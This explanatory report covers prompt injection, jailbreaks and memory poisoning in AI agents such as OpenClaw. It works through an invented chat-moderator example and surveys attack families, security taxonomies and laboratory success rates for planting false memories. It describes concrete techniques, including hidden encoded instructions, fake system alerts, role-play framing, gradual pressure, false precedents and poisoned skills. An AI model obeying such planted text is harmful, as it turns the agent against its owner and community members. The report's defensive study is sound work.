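# Prompt injection and jailbreaks in AI agents with persistent memory and public roles

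## How an agent with memory and a public role works

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model. Someone with no authority over the software puts text where the model will read it, and the model follows that text as an instruction. A jailbreak is input that gets a model to do something its provider's policies forbid, whoever sends it. Both problems are older than AI agents, but they do more damage in agents. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can use tools (send a message, run a program, delete a file) and act over many steps. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles the text the model reads, carries out the model's tool calls, and stores whatever the agent keeps.

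Some agents have persistent memory, which is text from one session that the agent reads again in later ones. Some also have a community-facing role, which is a job in a channel where many strangers can write. The owner is the person or organisation that configures the agent and may change its permissions. Anyone else whose text the agent might read is a non-owner. An agent with both persistent memory and a community-facing role reads a lot of text from non-owners and may keep some of it for weeks.

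This report uses an invented example throughout. A woman runs a chat server for a few thousand people who restore old radios, and she has set up an agent to moderate it. The agent reads the public channels and can remove members and post notices that everyone sees. It keeps a memory file of standing facts (such as which accounts have posted spam and which channel allows sales) and a daily log of what happened. She has instructed it in writing to warn a member twice before removing them.

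### One turn

Suppose a member reports that somebody's post links to a scam. The message starts a turn, and the harness builds one long text, the context, out of several pieces:

- standing rules from the provider and the harness;
- the owner's instructions;
- the memory file, and perhaps some log entries that a search turned up;
- recent messages in the channel, including the report and the post it complains about;
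- the results of any tools the agent has already used in this turn.

The model then continues the text. It takes the context as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the process. The continuation may be an ordinary reply or a tool call, which is a short structured string that names a tool and specifies what to do with it, in this case open the link. The harness recognises the string, fetches the page, adds its text to the context and runs the model again. The next continuation might be a warning to the person who posted the link, and the one after that a line for the daily log.

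The model itself retains none of this, because its weights don't change. If the next morning the moderator treats that person as already having one warning, it does so because yesterday's log line is back in the context. A false log line would have the same effect.

### OpenClaw's files and heartbeats

OpenClaw is an open-source harness that connects a model of the owner's choice to chat channels, tools, memory and a scheduler. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) gives a useful outside description of it and reports on a live exercise in which researchers tried to subvert OpenClaw agents. Each agent works from a folder of plain text files. The list below gives the files in version 2026.2.9.

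| File | Contents | How it reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Operating instructions: rules, priorities, how to use memory | Harness inserts it every turn |
| SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md | Persona, tone and boundaries; name and self-description | Harness inserts them every turn |
| USER.md, TOOLS.md | Facts about the user; notes on local tools | Harness inserts them every turn |
| HEARTBEAT.md | Checklist for scheduled check-ins | Harness inserts it every turn |
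| MEMORY.md | Long-term facts, preferences and decisions | Harness inserts it in private sessions only |
| Daily logs | Running notes, one file per day | Agent reads or searches them |

The details keep changing. OpenClaw's *System prompt*, a later page of the project's documentation, describes an agent that fetches daily logs on demand through search tools, though the harness can insert recent logs itself on the first turn after a reset. *Agent runtime*, a still later page, says the harness inserts the files on the first turn of a new session, and its list of files no longer includes TOOLS.md or HEARTBEAT.md. Throughout, the owner's rules and the agent's own notes have both been text files that end up in the same context.

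The agent can, by design, edit all of these files, including its operating instructions. An owner who wants shorter notices can say so in chat and have the agent write the preference down, so that it applies from then on. But a sentence the agent added to AGENTS.md after talking to a member looks the same to the model as one the owner typed. The private-session limit on MEMORY.md does not help much, because it restricts when the harness loads the file but not what goes into it.

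An agent may also write to memory without a user asking it to. When a conversation is nearly long enough to need compressing, OpenClaw first runs a silent turn that prompts the agent to save any information of lasting use. For the moderator, that conversation would contain several hours of members' posts.

A heartbeat is a scheduled wake-up. By default, the harness starts a turn every 30 minutes and tells the agent to go through the checklist in HEARTBEAT.md and raise anything that needs attention. The agent might answer an email, run a script or do nothing. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents, uses this schedule. An agent joins by installing a file of instructions from the site. That file tells the agent to add a step to its heartbeat checklist, so that every half hour it fetches a second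 file from Moltbook's server and follows it. Whoever controls that server can give new instructions to every agent that has joined, without going through the agents' owners.

In early 2026, these features worked less smoothly than their design suggests. Shapira and colleagues found that memory across sessions was fairly unreliable, that scheduled tasks often failed to run, and that their agents rarely used heartbeats to pursue a goal unless a human had told them how. They expected memory designs to improve quickly. Unreliable memory also makes attacks that depend on it unreliable, which is one reason to measure how often they succeed rather than infer it from the file layout.

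### Which rules are code

The agent's governance, meaning the rules meant to bind it, has three layers. The provider supplies the model, trains it to refuse certain requests, and publishes policies on its use. The owner writes instructions for the agent. The harness enforces permissions, which determine what tools the agent has, which of them need a human's approval, what files and networks they can reach, and whose messages can start a turn.

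Of these, only the harness's permissions are code that applies whatever the model outputs, although providers can also run filters in code outside the model. Training makes a forbidden output less likely, and a good instruction file may make it less likely still, but neither can stop a tool call once the model has produced it. The safety text that the harness puts in every prompt is "advisory", according to OpenClaw's documentation, and owners who want enforcement have to use tool policies, approvals, sandboxes (closed-off environments for running commands) and lists of permitted senders. Likewise, if an owner writes in AGENTS.md that the agent should not use the command shell, the shell is still available.

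The radio server's owner could put the two-warnings rule in AGENTS.md or in code. In AGENTS.md, it is one sentence among many in the agent's context, and a message might persuade the agent to ignore it. In code, the removal tool could count warnings in a database that the agent cannot edit, and reject any removal before the second warning. No message could then get the agent around the count. A message might still persuade it to issue two unfair warnings within a minute, because the code checks only that the warnings exist, not that they were deserved. Much of a moderator's job is this kind of judgement, which the owner cannot move into code.

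The strength of the code layer also depends on how the owner configures it. OpenClaw's default settings for a single trusted owner let the agent run commands on the host machine without approval prompts, and sandboxing is off until the owner turns it on. Some protections are fixed. For instance, the agent cannot use its configuration tool to loosen the approval settings. But Shapira and colleagues gave their agents an unrestricted shell, in some cases with administrator rights, and an agent with that much access may be able to reach the files that store its own limits.

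A public role makes the remaining protections harder to keep. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, most chat channels answer an unknown private sender with a pairing code and do not process the message. Groups need the owner's prior approval, and the agent usually responds there only when somebody mentions it. A moderator cannot work under these restrictions because it has to read messages from strangers. The restrictions also limit who can start a turn, but not what text comes with it. By default, quoted replies and thread history enter the context as received, including text from people who could not have started the turn.

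OpenClaw's developers assume one trusted operator per installation. They do not claim to protect an agent shared by mutually hostile users, and they warn that everyone who can message a tool-using agent can steer the same set of permissions. On the radio server, a few thousand people can message the agent. OpenClaw's newer page, *Prompt injection*, is less strict about groups in general but still advises extra caution in rooms where anyone can post.

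Moltbook offers some evidence on how the two kinds of rule work at scale. Zerhoudi and colleagues used 41 archived snapshots of the site to identify six changes to its instruction files, then compared the agents' activity before and after. Rate limits and content filters changed behaviour immediately, which was almost inevitable, since a server that rejects surplus posts will have fewer posts. Advice such as upvoting good posts had no visible effect until it became an explicit step in the checklist that agents execute. So even without an attacker, whether agents followed a written rule depended heavily on where it appeared in their instructions.

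### Injection and jailbreak compared

Direct prompt injection arrives in a message to the agent. For example, a member of the radio server posts what looks like an announcement from the management, telling the moderator to remove a rival, and the moderator removes him. This is a failure because the member had no right to order the removal, even though no provider objects to a moderator removing people.

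Indirect prompt injection arrives in content the agent reads while working. The moderator opens a link to check it for spam, and the page contains a sentence telling AI agents to post a notice recommending a particular shop. The member who shared the link may not know the sentence is there. Even an owner who lets nobody else message her agent is exposed through web pages, emails, attachments and anything else it opens.

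Suppose a member gets the moderator to give instructions for making a dangerous chemical by presenting the request as dialogue for a play. This is a jailbreak because the provider's policies forbid that output for everyone. The same request from the owner would also be a jailbreak, but it could not be an injection, since she has authority over the agent.

An attack can combine prompt injection with a jailbreak. A web page might tell the moderator to post those chemical instructions as a public notice and claim that the notice is part of a safety drill. The injection leads the agent to treat a stranger's text as an order, and the drill story gets the model past its training to refuse. An agent that resists either the injection or the jailbreak would block the attack.

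An agent should follow some instructions from non-owners. For example, the moderator ought to answer a member who asks when the next swap meet takes place. The role gives members limited authority, such as to ask questions and report posts, but few owners write down exactly where that authority ends. Whether a message counts as an injection can therefore depend on rules that the owner has mostly left unwritten.

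In May 2022 Jonathan Cefalu of the security company Preamble reported the weakness to OpenAI as "command injection", and a Twitter user asked whether services built on GPT-3 were open to something like SQL injection, which the user called "prompt injection". The programmer Simon Willison popularised the second term that September and later argued for keeping it separate from jailbreaking. In 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect injection and demonstrated it on systems including GPT-4. In the earlier cases a user attacked the developer's application, but indirect injection made the user the likely victim, because the author of a document could now attack them.

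### Why the model cannot simply separate the two

The model receives its context as one sequence of tokens. Harnesses use special tokens to mark where the system's rules end and a user's message begins, and providers train models to give more weight to text in some positions than in others. But the markers are part of the same sequence, and the extra weight is a learned tendency. No component processes the instructions first and then treats everything else only as data.

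It would be hard to fully separate data from instructions in a moderator agent, because the posts it reads have to affect what it does. A post that offers a radio for sale in the wrong channel should lead to a warning. A post reporting that a member's account has been stolen should probably get a faster response. The agent is useful because it responds to ordinary language from strangers. An injection is also ordinary language from a stranger, but it changes the agent's behaviour too much or in the wrong direction, and its grammar doesn't distinguish it from a legitimate post.

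Programs query databases in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection, a visitor enters text containing SQL syntax, the program pastes it into a query without making it safe, and the database runs part of it as a command. Prompt injection is similar in the main respect, because commands and data share the same channel and an attacker who is only supposed to supply data can also supply commands.

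The remedy for SQL injection does not carry over to prompt injection. SQL has a formal grammar, so a programmer can send the database the fixed structure of a query and the visitor's text separately. The database determines the command from that structure alone, and nothing in the text can alter it afterwards. A language model has no equivalent stage at which the command is already final. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre drew this contrast in December 2025, warned that prompt injection may never be fully fixed in the way SQL injection can be, and advised organisations to work on limiting the damage.

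OpenClaw partially defends against prompt injection by wrapping outside text in labelled boundaries and removing strings that some self-hosted systems would mistake for the special tokens that open a new speaker's turn. This prevents a web page from forging a message from the system, but the page can still contain persuasive text. OpenClaw's developers claim only that the filter closes one specific bypass.

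Prompt injection also differs from SQL injection in that it works only some of the time. OpenClaw's documentation cites a public contest with 272,000 attacks on agents, in which success rates ran from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both 2025 models. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful act and also hid it from the user, so the rate for the act alone could be higher. Even a 0.5% success rate is a risk on a public channel, because attackers can try many times. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability 0.005, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which passes one half at about 140 attempts. This is only a rough estimate, because real attempts are not independent and a contest average may not transfer to a radio forum.

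Memory weakens the separation further. While the scam page is in the context, a wrapper labels it as outside text. But if the moderator then writes in its daily log that the server now recommends a certain shop, the claim is stored in the agent's own words. Unless the harness records where the sentence came from (its provenance), the label is lost, and the next day the claim appears in the context alongside the agent's other notes. This is the basic mechanism of memory poisoning. It resembles second-order injection in databases, where a program stores hostile text safely and a later query runs it, except that a database query can still keep the stored text separate from the command.

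## The known families of injection

Poisoned memory is one of many ways a stranger's text can steer an agent. The table below compares eleven families of injection by where the text enters, how long its effect lasts, and why the model might treat it as having authority. Real attacks often combine several families. For instance, a role-play story can arrive inside an image and leave a false entry in the agent's memory.

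| Family | Where the text enters | How long it lasts | Apparent authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain override | A message to the agent | While the message is in the context | Emphatic wording, recent position |
| Instructions in content | Web pages, emails, posts | While in the context, and again whenever the agent retrieves it | The agent opened the content to do its job |
| Encoded or image-borne instructions | Any text channel, images, sound | As long as the carrier | None of its own |
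| Imitation system messages | Messages or content | While in the context | Resemblance to text from the harness, provider or platform |
| Role framing and impersonation | Usually messages | As long as the role holds | A claimed identity, or a story that suspends the rules |
| Gradual pressure | A series of messages | The conversation, or longer if the agent logs it | The agent's own earlier concessions |
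| False facts or preferences | Anything the agent might note down | Until somebody corrects the entry | Presence in the agent's own notes |
| False records of success | Content that resembles a record of a task | Until somebody corrects the entry | Apparent proof that a method worked |
| Linked documents that outsiders can edit | A saved link | As long as the agent consults the link | Approval of an earlier version |
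| Poisoned skills and tool descriptions | Installation, or a skill the agent writes itself | Until somebody removes or repairs them | Status as operating instructions |
| Text that agents pass on | Other agents' messages and posts | As long as copies circulate | A familiar or cooperating sender |

### Families that work within a session

The simplest attack is a message that tells the agent to disregard its earlier instructions. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, attribute its early successes to a naive conflict of priorities, in which the model sometimes followed the attacker's request instead of the system's rules. On the radio server, a member might announce that the two-warnings rule no longer applies and demand an immediate removal. The post is undisguised, so training and filters have a fair chance of catching it. Its effect normally ends when it drops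 out of the context, unless the moderator has recorded the supposed rule change in its log.

With indirect injection, one attack through a web page, email or forum post can reach many agents. Suppose an attacker adds hostile text to a popular online catalogue of radio valves that members link to every day. The moderator reads that text each time it checks one of those links, and so does every other agent that opens the catalogue.

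Attackers can also write an instruction in a form that people or filters will miss. Brodt and colleagues list Unicode characters that a model reads but the screen does not show, text in the same colour as its background, Base64 (a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols), and words drawn with keyboard characters. Models that accept images or sound can pick up instructions from those as well. The radio server's members constantly post photographs of dials and circuit diagrams, and a few words in the corner of one would reach the moderator even if a filter checked all the text. Hidden instructions can also outlast the session. *Logic-layer Prompt Control Injection (LPCI)* (2025) describes encoded text that sits in an agent's memory, which often has no integrity checks, and takes effect when the system replays it.

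An imitation system message looks like text from the harness, the provider or the chat platform. OpenClaw's filter for forged special tokens does not stop imitations written in ordinary words. For example, a member could post a fake automatic alert confirming that a named account is fraudulent. If the harness labels the post with its sender, the model has evidence that a member wrote it, but it still has to give that label more weight than the post's contents.

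Role framing redefines the agent, the speaker or the situation. Models can continue a story in character, so an attacker can invent a character or scene to which the rules do not apply. For example, members might hold a mock trial in the off-topic channel, with the moderator as a judge who can banish people. The removal tool still works during the game, so a banishment could remove a real member. Impersonation is simpler. A member changes his display name to the owner's and gives orders. A harness can defeat this by checking the account's fixed identifier, but it cannot verify the claim of a member who says, under his own name, that the owner asked him to pass something on.

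Some attackers work over many turns, making each request go slightly further than the last. The model's earlier replies become part of the context for its next one. Defences that examine one message at a time can miss this, because no single message looks alarming. For example, a member might get an AI moderator to agree first that a rival's posts are borderline, then that repeated borderline posts deserve a warning, and then that the rival already has two warnings. In a public channel, several accounts can take turns making these requests. If the moderator logs each concession, the attackers can continue from there the next day.

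### Families that leave something behind

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four routes by which text gets into an agent's long-term memory:

- some text tells the agent to remember something, and it does;
- the system prompt has a standing policy of saving useful information, and the agent judges that something qualifies;
- the harness has the agent summarise a long conversation into memory when the context fills up or the session ends;
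- the agent turns a task it has just finished into a reusable procedure.

If the model accepts a direct order to remember something, the attacker can dictate what it stores. The other routes depend on the model's judgement, so the attacker has to supply material that seems worth keeping.

That material may be a false fact. A member could mention in passing that an account belongs to a known fraudster, and the moderator saves the claim in its notes. Three weeks later, it refuses to let that person post in the sales channel. A false preference may be worse, because it appears to carry the owner's authority. If the memory file says she likes spammers removed without warning, the moderator has a reason to break her written rule, because doing so appears to be what she wants.

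Repetition helps a false claim survive summarising. Dash and colleagues describe attacks that repeat a claim across several inputs, in identical or varied wording, so that the model treats it as important. An outsider may also be able to make the summary happen sooner by posting long content that fills the context. Neither tactic would look strange on a busy chat server. Several accounts could repeat a rumour over an afternoon, and it would appear throughout the conversation by the time the moderator silently saved its memory.

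*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of poisoned memory: a single harmful record, a set of harmless-looking fragments, and a dormant record that matters only in a particular situation. The moderator might store fragments on different days saying that the server has a new parts supplier, that the supplier offers members a discount, and that its shop is at a certain address. Each note looks like ordinary news, but together they lead the moderator to recommend a scam site. A dormant note might affect only the monthly swap-meet announcement, so an owner who tested the moderator in any other week would see nothing wrong.

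The delay can also be much shorter. In one class of attack in the study by Dash and colleagues, the agent writes to memory after the user gives an ordinary affirmative reply. Brodt and colleagues report the same technique against agents that fix their plan before reading any outside content. The hostile text sets a condition for the action. When the user's harmless reply meets that condition in a later turn, the agent acts, and the reply seems to have started the action.

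Agents that save their experiences are vulnerable to false precedents. The attacker invents a record of a past task in the agent's own format, including what the task was, what the agent did and how it turned out. A member of the radio server could share a supposed incident report in which a moderator stopped a wave of spam by removing every account created that week. If the moderator stores this as its own experience, it may do the same when spam next appears, even though nobody told it to and the report may not mention the two-warnings rule.

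A saved link can stay the same while the text behind it changes. The owner might approve a shared document of community guidelines and have the moderator consult it every morning. Anyone with editing rights could then alter the guidelines after her review, as happened with an agent's editable "constitution" in the exercise by Shapira and colleagues. Moltbook's half-hourly instruction file gives the site's operator the same power. In October 2024 a researcher demonstrated a hostile version on ChatGPT by storing an instruction in its memory to keep fetching new commands from a page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Brodt and colleagues count this as the first remote control of a model through its prompts. A web address can also change owners. The same survey mentions a 2025 attack on Salesforce's Agentforce that used an expired domain, bought for five dollars, which the product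 still trusted as a place to send data.

A skill is a file of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Tools come with written descriptions, which the harness puts in the context to explain how to use them. The agent is supposed to follow both, so hostile text in either starts with more authority than text on a web page. The radio server's owner might install a free spam-detection skill that contains one extra step, such as sending the member list to an outside address. In the demonstrations that Brodt and colleagues collected, a malicious tool server stole users' conversation history, and a skill file led Anthropic's Claude Cowork to leak files.

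Agents that write their own skills can acquire a harmful one without installing anything. Dash and colleagues studied this in Hermes, an open-source agent made by Nous Research. An outsider shapes a task so that it includes a bad step, and the agent saves the whole sequence as a skill. Hermes can revise the skill after using it. It treats steps that ran without an error as sound, so later revisions can build on the bad step and make it harder to remove. The study did not test this attack on OpenClaw, which lacked the feature.

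Agents also read what other agents write. If a second bot on the radio server posts a daily digest of restoration news, the moderator may treat the digest as routine, although its contents come from websites that neither bot controls. The moderator could then repeat any hostile text in its own notices. In March 2024 researchers demonstrated a worm, Morris II, that got email assistants to copy hostile text into their outgoing mail, where other assistants would read it. One successful injection can lead to many more this way, though how often this happens on public platforms would have to be measured.

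### How researchers classify these attacks

Dash and colleagues start from the weaknesses that make memory attacks possible, and they find nine at three levels. Two are in the model, which does not reliably separate instructions from data and loses track of which source a statement came from. Two are in the prompts: vague policies on what to save, and summarising instructions that do not distinguish trusted sources from untrusted ones. The remaining five belong to the system around the model:

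- no step checks an entry between the decision to save it and storage;
- text from all sources shares one context;
- outsiders can influence when summarising happens;
- no step inspects a new skill;
- self-improvement can reinforce a poisoned skill.

This arrangement helps decide who could fix each problem. The radio server's owner can quickly rewrite a vague saving policy, but she cannot retrain the model, and the harness's developers would have to add a missing check on writes.

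The study then defines six classes of attack by the weaknesses they exploit. Three are "strong-signal", meaning that a classifier could in principle detect them in the raw text: explicit commands to remember, conditional commands, and repetition aimed at the summariser. Three are "weak-signal": plausible facts that fit the saving policy, false precedents, and bad steps in self-written skills. Classifying repetition as strong-signal seems generous, because if five accounts each put a rumour in their own words, without a command or trigger condition, a classifier that reads one post at a time would have little to find.

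Brodt and colleagues argue that prompt injection has grown into a way of delivering malware, and they call the result promptware. To describe it, they borrow the kill chain, which security analysts use to break an intrusion into stages. Their chain has seven stages, shown here with what each could look like on the radio server.

| Stage | Meaning | On the radio server |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Hostile text enters the context | The moderator reads a member's post |
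| Privilege escalation | The model does something it would otherwise refuse | A role-play gets past a rule |
| Reconnaissance | The attack uses the model to find out what is within reach | The moderator lists its tools and channels |
| Persistence | The text survives for later use | The moderator saves it in its notes |
| Command and control | The attacker can send new orders | The moderator checks an outside page daily |
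| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other agents, users or systems | A notice carries the text to a partner server's agent |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets the intended result | The moderator posts a scam |

Attackers can skip or merge stages, except that command and control requires persistence first. In a traditional intrusion, attackers do reconnaissance before they break in, but promptware can do it afterwards using the victim's own model. The attacker therefore does not need to know in advance which application will read the text.

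The survey applies this chain to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. Its table lists persistence in none of the three incidents from 2023, five of the twelve from 2024 (the text also gives six), and twelve of the 21 from 2025 and early 2026. Remote control through prompts appears only twice, and no attack goes beyond five stages. The authors chose prominent cases, many of them demonstrations by security researchers, so the rising count is weak evidence of how often criminals achieve persistence, though it is good evidence that persistence is possible in many products.

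The 17 persistent cases also differ in how the hostile text persisted. In nine, it stayed in a mailbox, document store or similar place until the application retrieved it. Six involved what the survey calls retrieval-independent persistence, where the application loads the text in every later interaction without a search. The other two persisted in a code repository and within a single session. The six are the best starting point for counting how many of the 36 attacks poisoned an agent's own memory, though some of them changed a coding tool's settings instead.

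OWASP, an open community that publishes security guidance, takes a third approach. Its Top 10 for Agentic Applications (OWASP, 2025) lists risks for organisations to manage. The first, Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01), covers malicious content that changes an agent's objectives or decisions, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. Most of the single-session families fit there. Poisoned skills and tool descriptions fit under Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (ASI04), and false memories under Memory and Context Poisoning (ASI06). Text passed between agents could come under Insecure Inter-Agent Communication (ASI07).

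The other six entries mostly concern what goes wrong once an agent is under someone's influence or has too much power: Tool Misuse and Exploitation (ASI02), Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03), Unexpected Code Execution (ASI05), Cascading Failures (ASI08), Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (ASI09) and Rogue Agents (ASI10). One attack can therefore fall under several entries. A poisoned skill that saves a false note and then deletes a channel would involve at least ASI04, ASI06 and ASI02. Even the memory entry overlaps with others. *OWASP ASI06*, a summary of that entry by the security vendor PointGuard AI, includes contaminated memory that spreads between cooperating agents, which is also a communication problem. This overlap matters little in a checklist, but it makes the list a poor basis for counting attacks.

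### Where the classifications disagree

Suppose the moderator's memory contains a false claim that a certain account ran a scam last year. The owner has told the moderator to keep known scammers out of the sales channel, so it shuts that person out. The moderator has followed only the owner's order, because the false claim contains no instruction.

Dash and colleagues would not call this prompt injection. They consider memory poisoning "fundamentally different" because an injection carries explicit commands and has to be in the context each time it works, whereas poisoning needs only one successful write and can look like legitimate information. Their own taxonomy doesn't support so sharp a contrast, because it includes explicit commands to remember something. Such a command is a prompt injection by any ordinary definition, even though its result is a memory entry.

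Others keep the two together. Gadgil (2026), in *Bad Memory*, treats persistent memory as a change in the threat model for prompt injection. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), by a co-lead of the ASI06 entry, describes an attack on the coding agent Claude Code as "persistent prompt injection" and classifies it as memory poisoning. Its account of ASI06 refers to attacker-controlled content that the system continues to trust, which would include a false fact. Gao and colleagues avoid the problem by listing facts, preferences, instructions and task states as four possible targets of one kind of attack. A false fact fits awkwardly into Brodt and colleagues' kill chain, because they define persistence as the survival of malicious instructions but promptware as any input that manipulates a model's behaviour.

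If prompt injection means text that the model follows as an instruction, the false line is memory poisoning without injection. A filter that searches for commands will find none in it. The detectors that Dash and colleagues tested did worse on weak-signal attacks than on strong-signal ones. To catch the false line, the harness or the owner would have to check who supplied it or whether it is true.

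A second disagreement is over what counts as a jailbreak. Brodt and colleagues count any case where a model breaks either its safety training or an explicit instruction from the application's developer. By that standard, a member who talks the moderator out of the two-warnings rule has jailbroken the moderator. Under the narrower definition, which depends on the provider's policies, he has only injected an instruction. Studies that use the wider definition will report more jailbreaks from the same events.

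The word "persistence" also has no single meaning. If a hostile post sits in the radio server's archive until a search retrieves it, Brodt and colleagues would call that persistence, but Dash and colleagues would call it memory poisoning only if the agent wrote something to its memory. The kill chain's division between external stores that need a search and internal memory that always loads also doesn't fit every agent. OpenClaw's daily logs are the agent's own memory, but they usually reach the model only when it looks for them. Hermes inserts a copy of its memory at the start of each session, so a false note would be in its context every time, not just some of the time as in OpenClaw.

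The schemes also assume different attackers. Dash and colleagues exclude attackers who can write to the agent as users, as well as memory that several users share. Their attacker has to plant text in a web page or an email and wait for the agent to read it. Gao and colleagues allow poisoned content to arrive through user messages, tool results and other agents, which is closer to the moderator's position. On the radio server, a few thousand people can write to the agent directly, and anything they write may end up in the one memory file it uses for everybody.

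## Laboratory experiments on poisoned memory

A false note in an agent's memory has no effect until the agent retrieves it and relies on it. The moderator, for instance, would have to retrieve its false note about a fraudster when that account next posts, and then rely on it. Several groups have measured these steps in simulated settings. Attacks often succeed in these simulations, but the rates vary widely with the model, the memory system and the later request, and the studies do not all define success the same way.

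### Three stages

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, set out the steps formally. Let M be the set of memories an agent holds. In one session the agent receives an input U, which consists of a request q and any content d that comes with it, such as a document or a web page. A writing mechanism W then chooses what to save, and the new memory M′ is the old one plus whatever W adds:

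M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

In a later session the agent receives a new input U′. A retrieval mechanism R selects memories from M′, and the model G produces a response y from the input and the selected memories:

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

The attacker can alter d, but he cannot read the memory, write to it directly or take part in the later session. For his false memory m to have its effect, three things must happen:

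- W saves it, so that m belongs to W(U, M);
- R selects it, so that m belongs to R(U′, M′);
- G acts on it, so that y serves the attacker's aim and not the user's.

The write rate is the share of attempts that get past the first stage. The retrieval rate is the share of stored memories that a later session recalls, and the use rate is the share of recalled memories that change what the agent does. An attack works end to end only if it passes all three stages:

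P(success) = P(write) × P(retrieve | write) × P(use | write and retrieve)

The vertical bar means "given". The equation is guaranteed to hold only if each rate comes from cases that passed the earlier stages, so multiplying rates from separate experiments can give the wrong answer.

### How often agents stored a false memory

Pulipaka and colleagues built 700 pairs of a document and a false memory that an attacker might want stored. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, legal filings, code and patents. In 500 pairs, the false memory concerned how the assistant talks (a behaviour goal), such as an invented preference for some brand. In the other 200, it concerned what the assistant does with its tools (an agent-action goal), such as a false claim that the user always wants exported files sent to a certain address. On the radio server, the first kind might lead the moderator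 to recommend a particular shop, and the second might lead it to send out the member list.

The researchers tested six models in two setups. In one, the model saves memories itself by calling a tool, as ChatGPT does. In the other, a separate memory manager processes the conversation and selects what to save, as in the open-source system Mem0. An automated search found reusable wording that could carry many different false memories inside documents that were not used in the search. A second model judged whether the stored entry kept the attacker's meaning, so an unrelated note did not count as a success.

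| Model | Behaviour goals, model writes | Behaviour goals, manager writes | Agent-action goals, model writes | Agent-action goals, manager writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
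| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 stood out, especially on agent-action goals. It often refused the attempt openly, whereas the other models more often ignored the attacks that failed on them. Every model stored fewer false memories when a separate manager wrote to memory. However, the manager may run after the agent has taken in the hostile text, which is too late for a check during the conversation. An owner who reads only her chat with the agent may not see that anything was written to memory.

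The write rate depends on the harness as well as the model. When the researchers ran GPT-5.5 in harnesses that imitated Claude's or Gemini's, which display documents and describe the memory tool differently, its write rate fell from near the maximum. An owner could therefore change her agent's exposure by switching harnesses, even if she kept the same model. Claude stayed fairly resistant on agent-action goals even in more permissive harnesses, which suggests that its training accounts for some of the difference between models.

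The rate also depends on the attack. A simpler method, which hid the false memory in a fake user review, got 4.2% of behaviour goals into GPT-5.5's memory, compared with 99.8% for the optimised wording. The same method reached 79.0% with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If the researchers had tried only the fake review, GPT-5.5 would have looked like one of the safest models in the group.

It may be harder to get hostile text into an agent's memory when that memory is kept in files. In tests of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, untrusted outside content has seldom led the agent to overwrite its own memory files. But if someone has already put hostile text in those files, it can still steer the current session and later ones.

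### What happened in later sessions

To test the retrieval and use stages, Pulipaka and colleagues took 200 goals of each kind and started new sessions without the hostile document. The behaviour tests were conversations of three to six turns, and the agent-action tests ran in a simulated environment built with OpenClaw. Half of the later requests were on a topic related to the false memory.

| Range across the six models | Related request | Unrelated request |
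|---|---|---|
| Retrieval rate, behaviour goals | 90–95% | 3–8% |
| Use rate, behaviour goals | 42–85% | 0–6% |
| Retrieval rate, agent-action goals | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| Use rate, agent-action goals | 60–89% | 6–17% |
| End-to-end success, behaviour goals | 41.0–73.9% | 0–1.0% |
| End-to-end success, agent-action goals | 3.0–66.0% | 0–5.0% |

The most quoted result, 60–89%, is the use rate for agent-action goals with a related request. It excludes attacks that failed at the write or retrieval stage. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, acted on a recalled false memory in 60% of related cases, but it stored so few false memories that very few attacks on it could have worked from start to finish.

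Relevance to the task made the largest difference. The researchers think a false memory works best when it resembles helpful background, such as a preference or a step in a workflow, because the model can then follow it while appearing to do what the user asked. For example, a false note about which shop members like could easily affect the moderator's reply to a member who asks where to buy valves, but it would do little while the moderator is sorting out an argument about soldering.

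These retrieval rates come from a setup in which another model picks the relevant memories. Some products put every stored memory in the context, so retrieval is certain and a stored false memory can fail only at the use stage. For GPT-5.4, with an agent-action goal and an unrelated request, the three rates multiply to 0.97 × 0.13 × 0.14, or about 2%. With every memory in the context, the product would be 0.97 × 1 × 0.14, or about 14%, if the use rate stayed the same. Selective retrieval is thus a partial defence against false memories, although its designers mostly wanted to save space.

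### A gap in the arithmetic

GPT-5.4's rates for agent-action goals with a related request are 97% for writing, 98% for retrieval and 83% for use. Multiplying these rates suggests that about 79% of attacks should succeed, but the highest end-to-end rate reported for any model on these goals is 66%.

Dependence between the stages cannot explain the gap. GPT-5.4 may be less inclined to act on the memories it stores most readily, but at most 3% of attacks fail at the first stage, 2% at the second and 17% at the third. Even if no two of these failures overlapped, they would add up to at most 22%, and at least 78% of attacks would still succeed.

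The choice of regime doesn't explain it well either. If the end-to-end figures assumed that a separate manager did the writing, GPT-5.4's product would drop to about 50%, well below 66%. But Claude Sonnet 4.6's rates for behaviour goals would then multiply to 0.136 × 0.91 × 0.69, or about 9%, far below the lowest end-to-end rate reported for those goals, which is 41%. When the model does the writing, Claude's product is 40%, close to the reported 41%.

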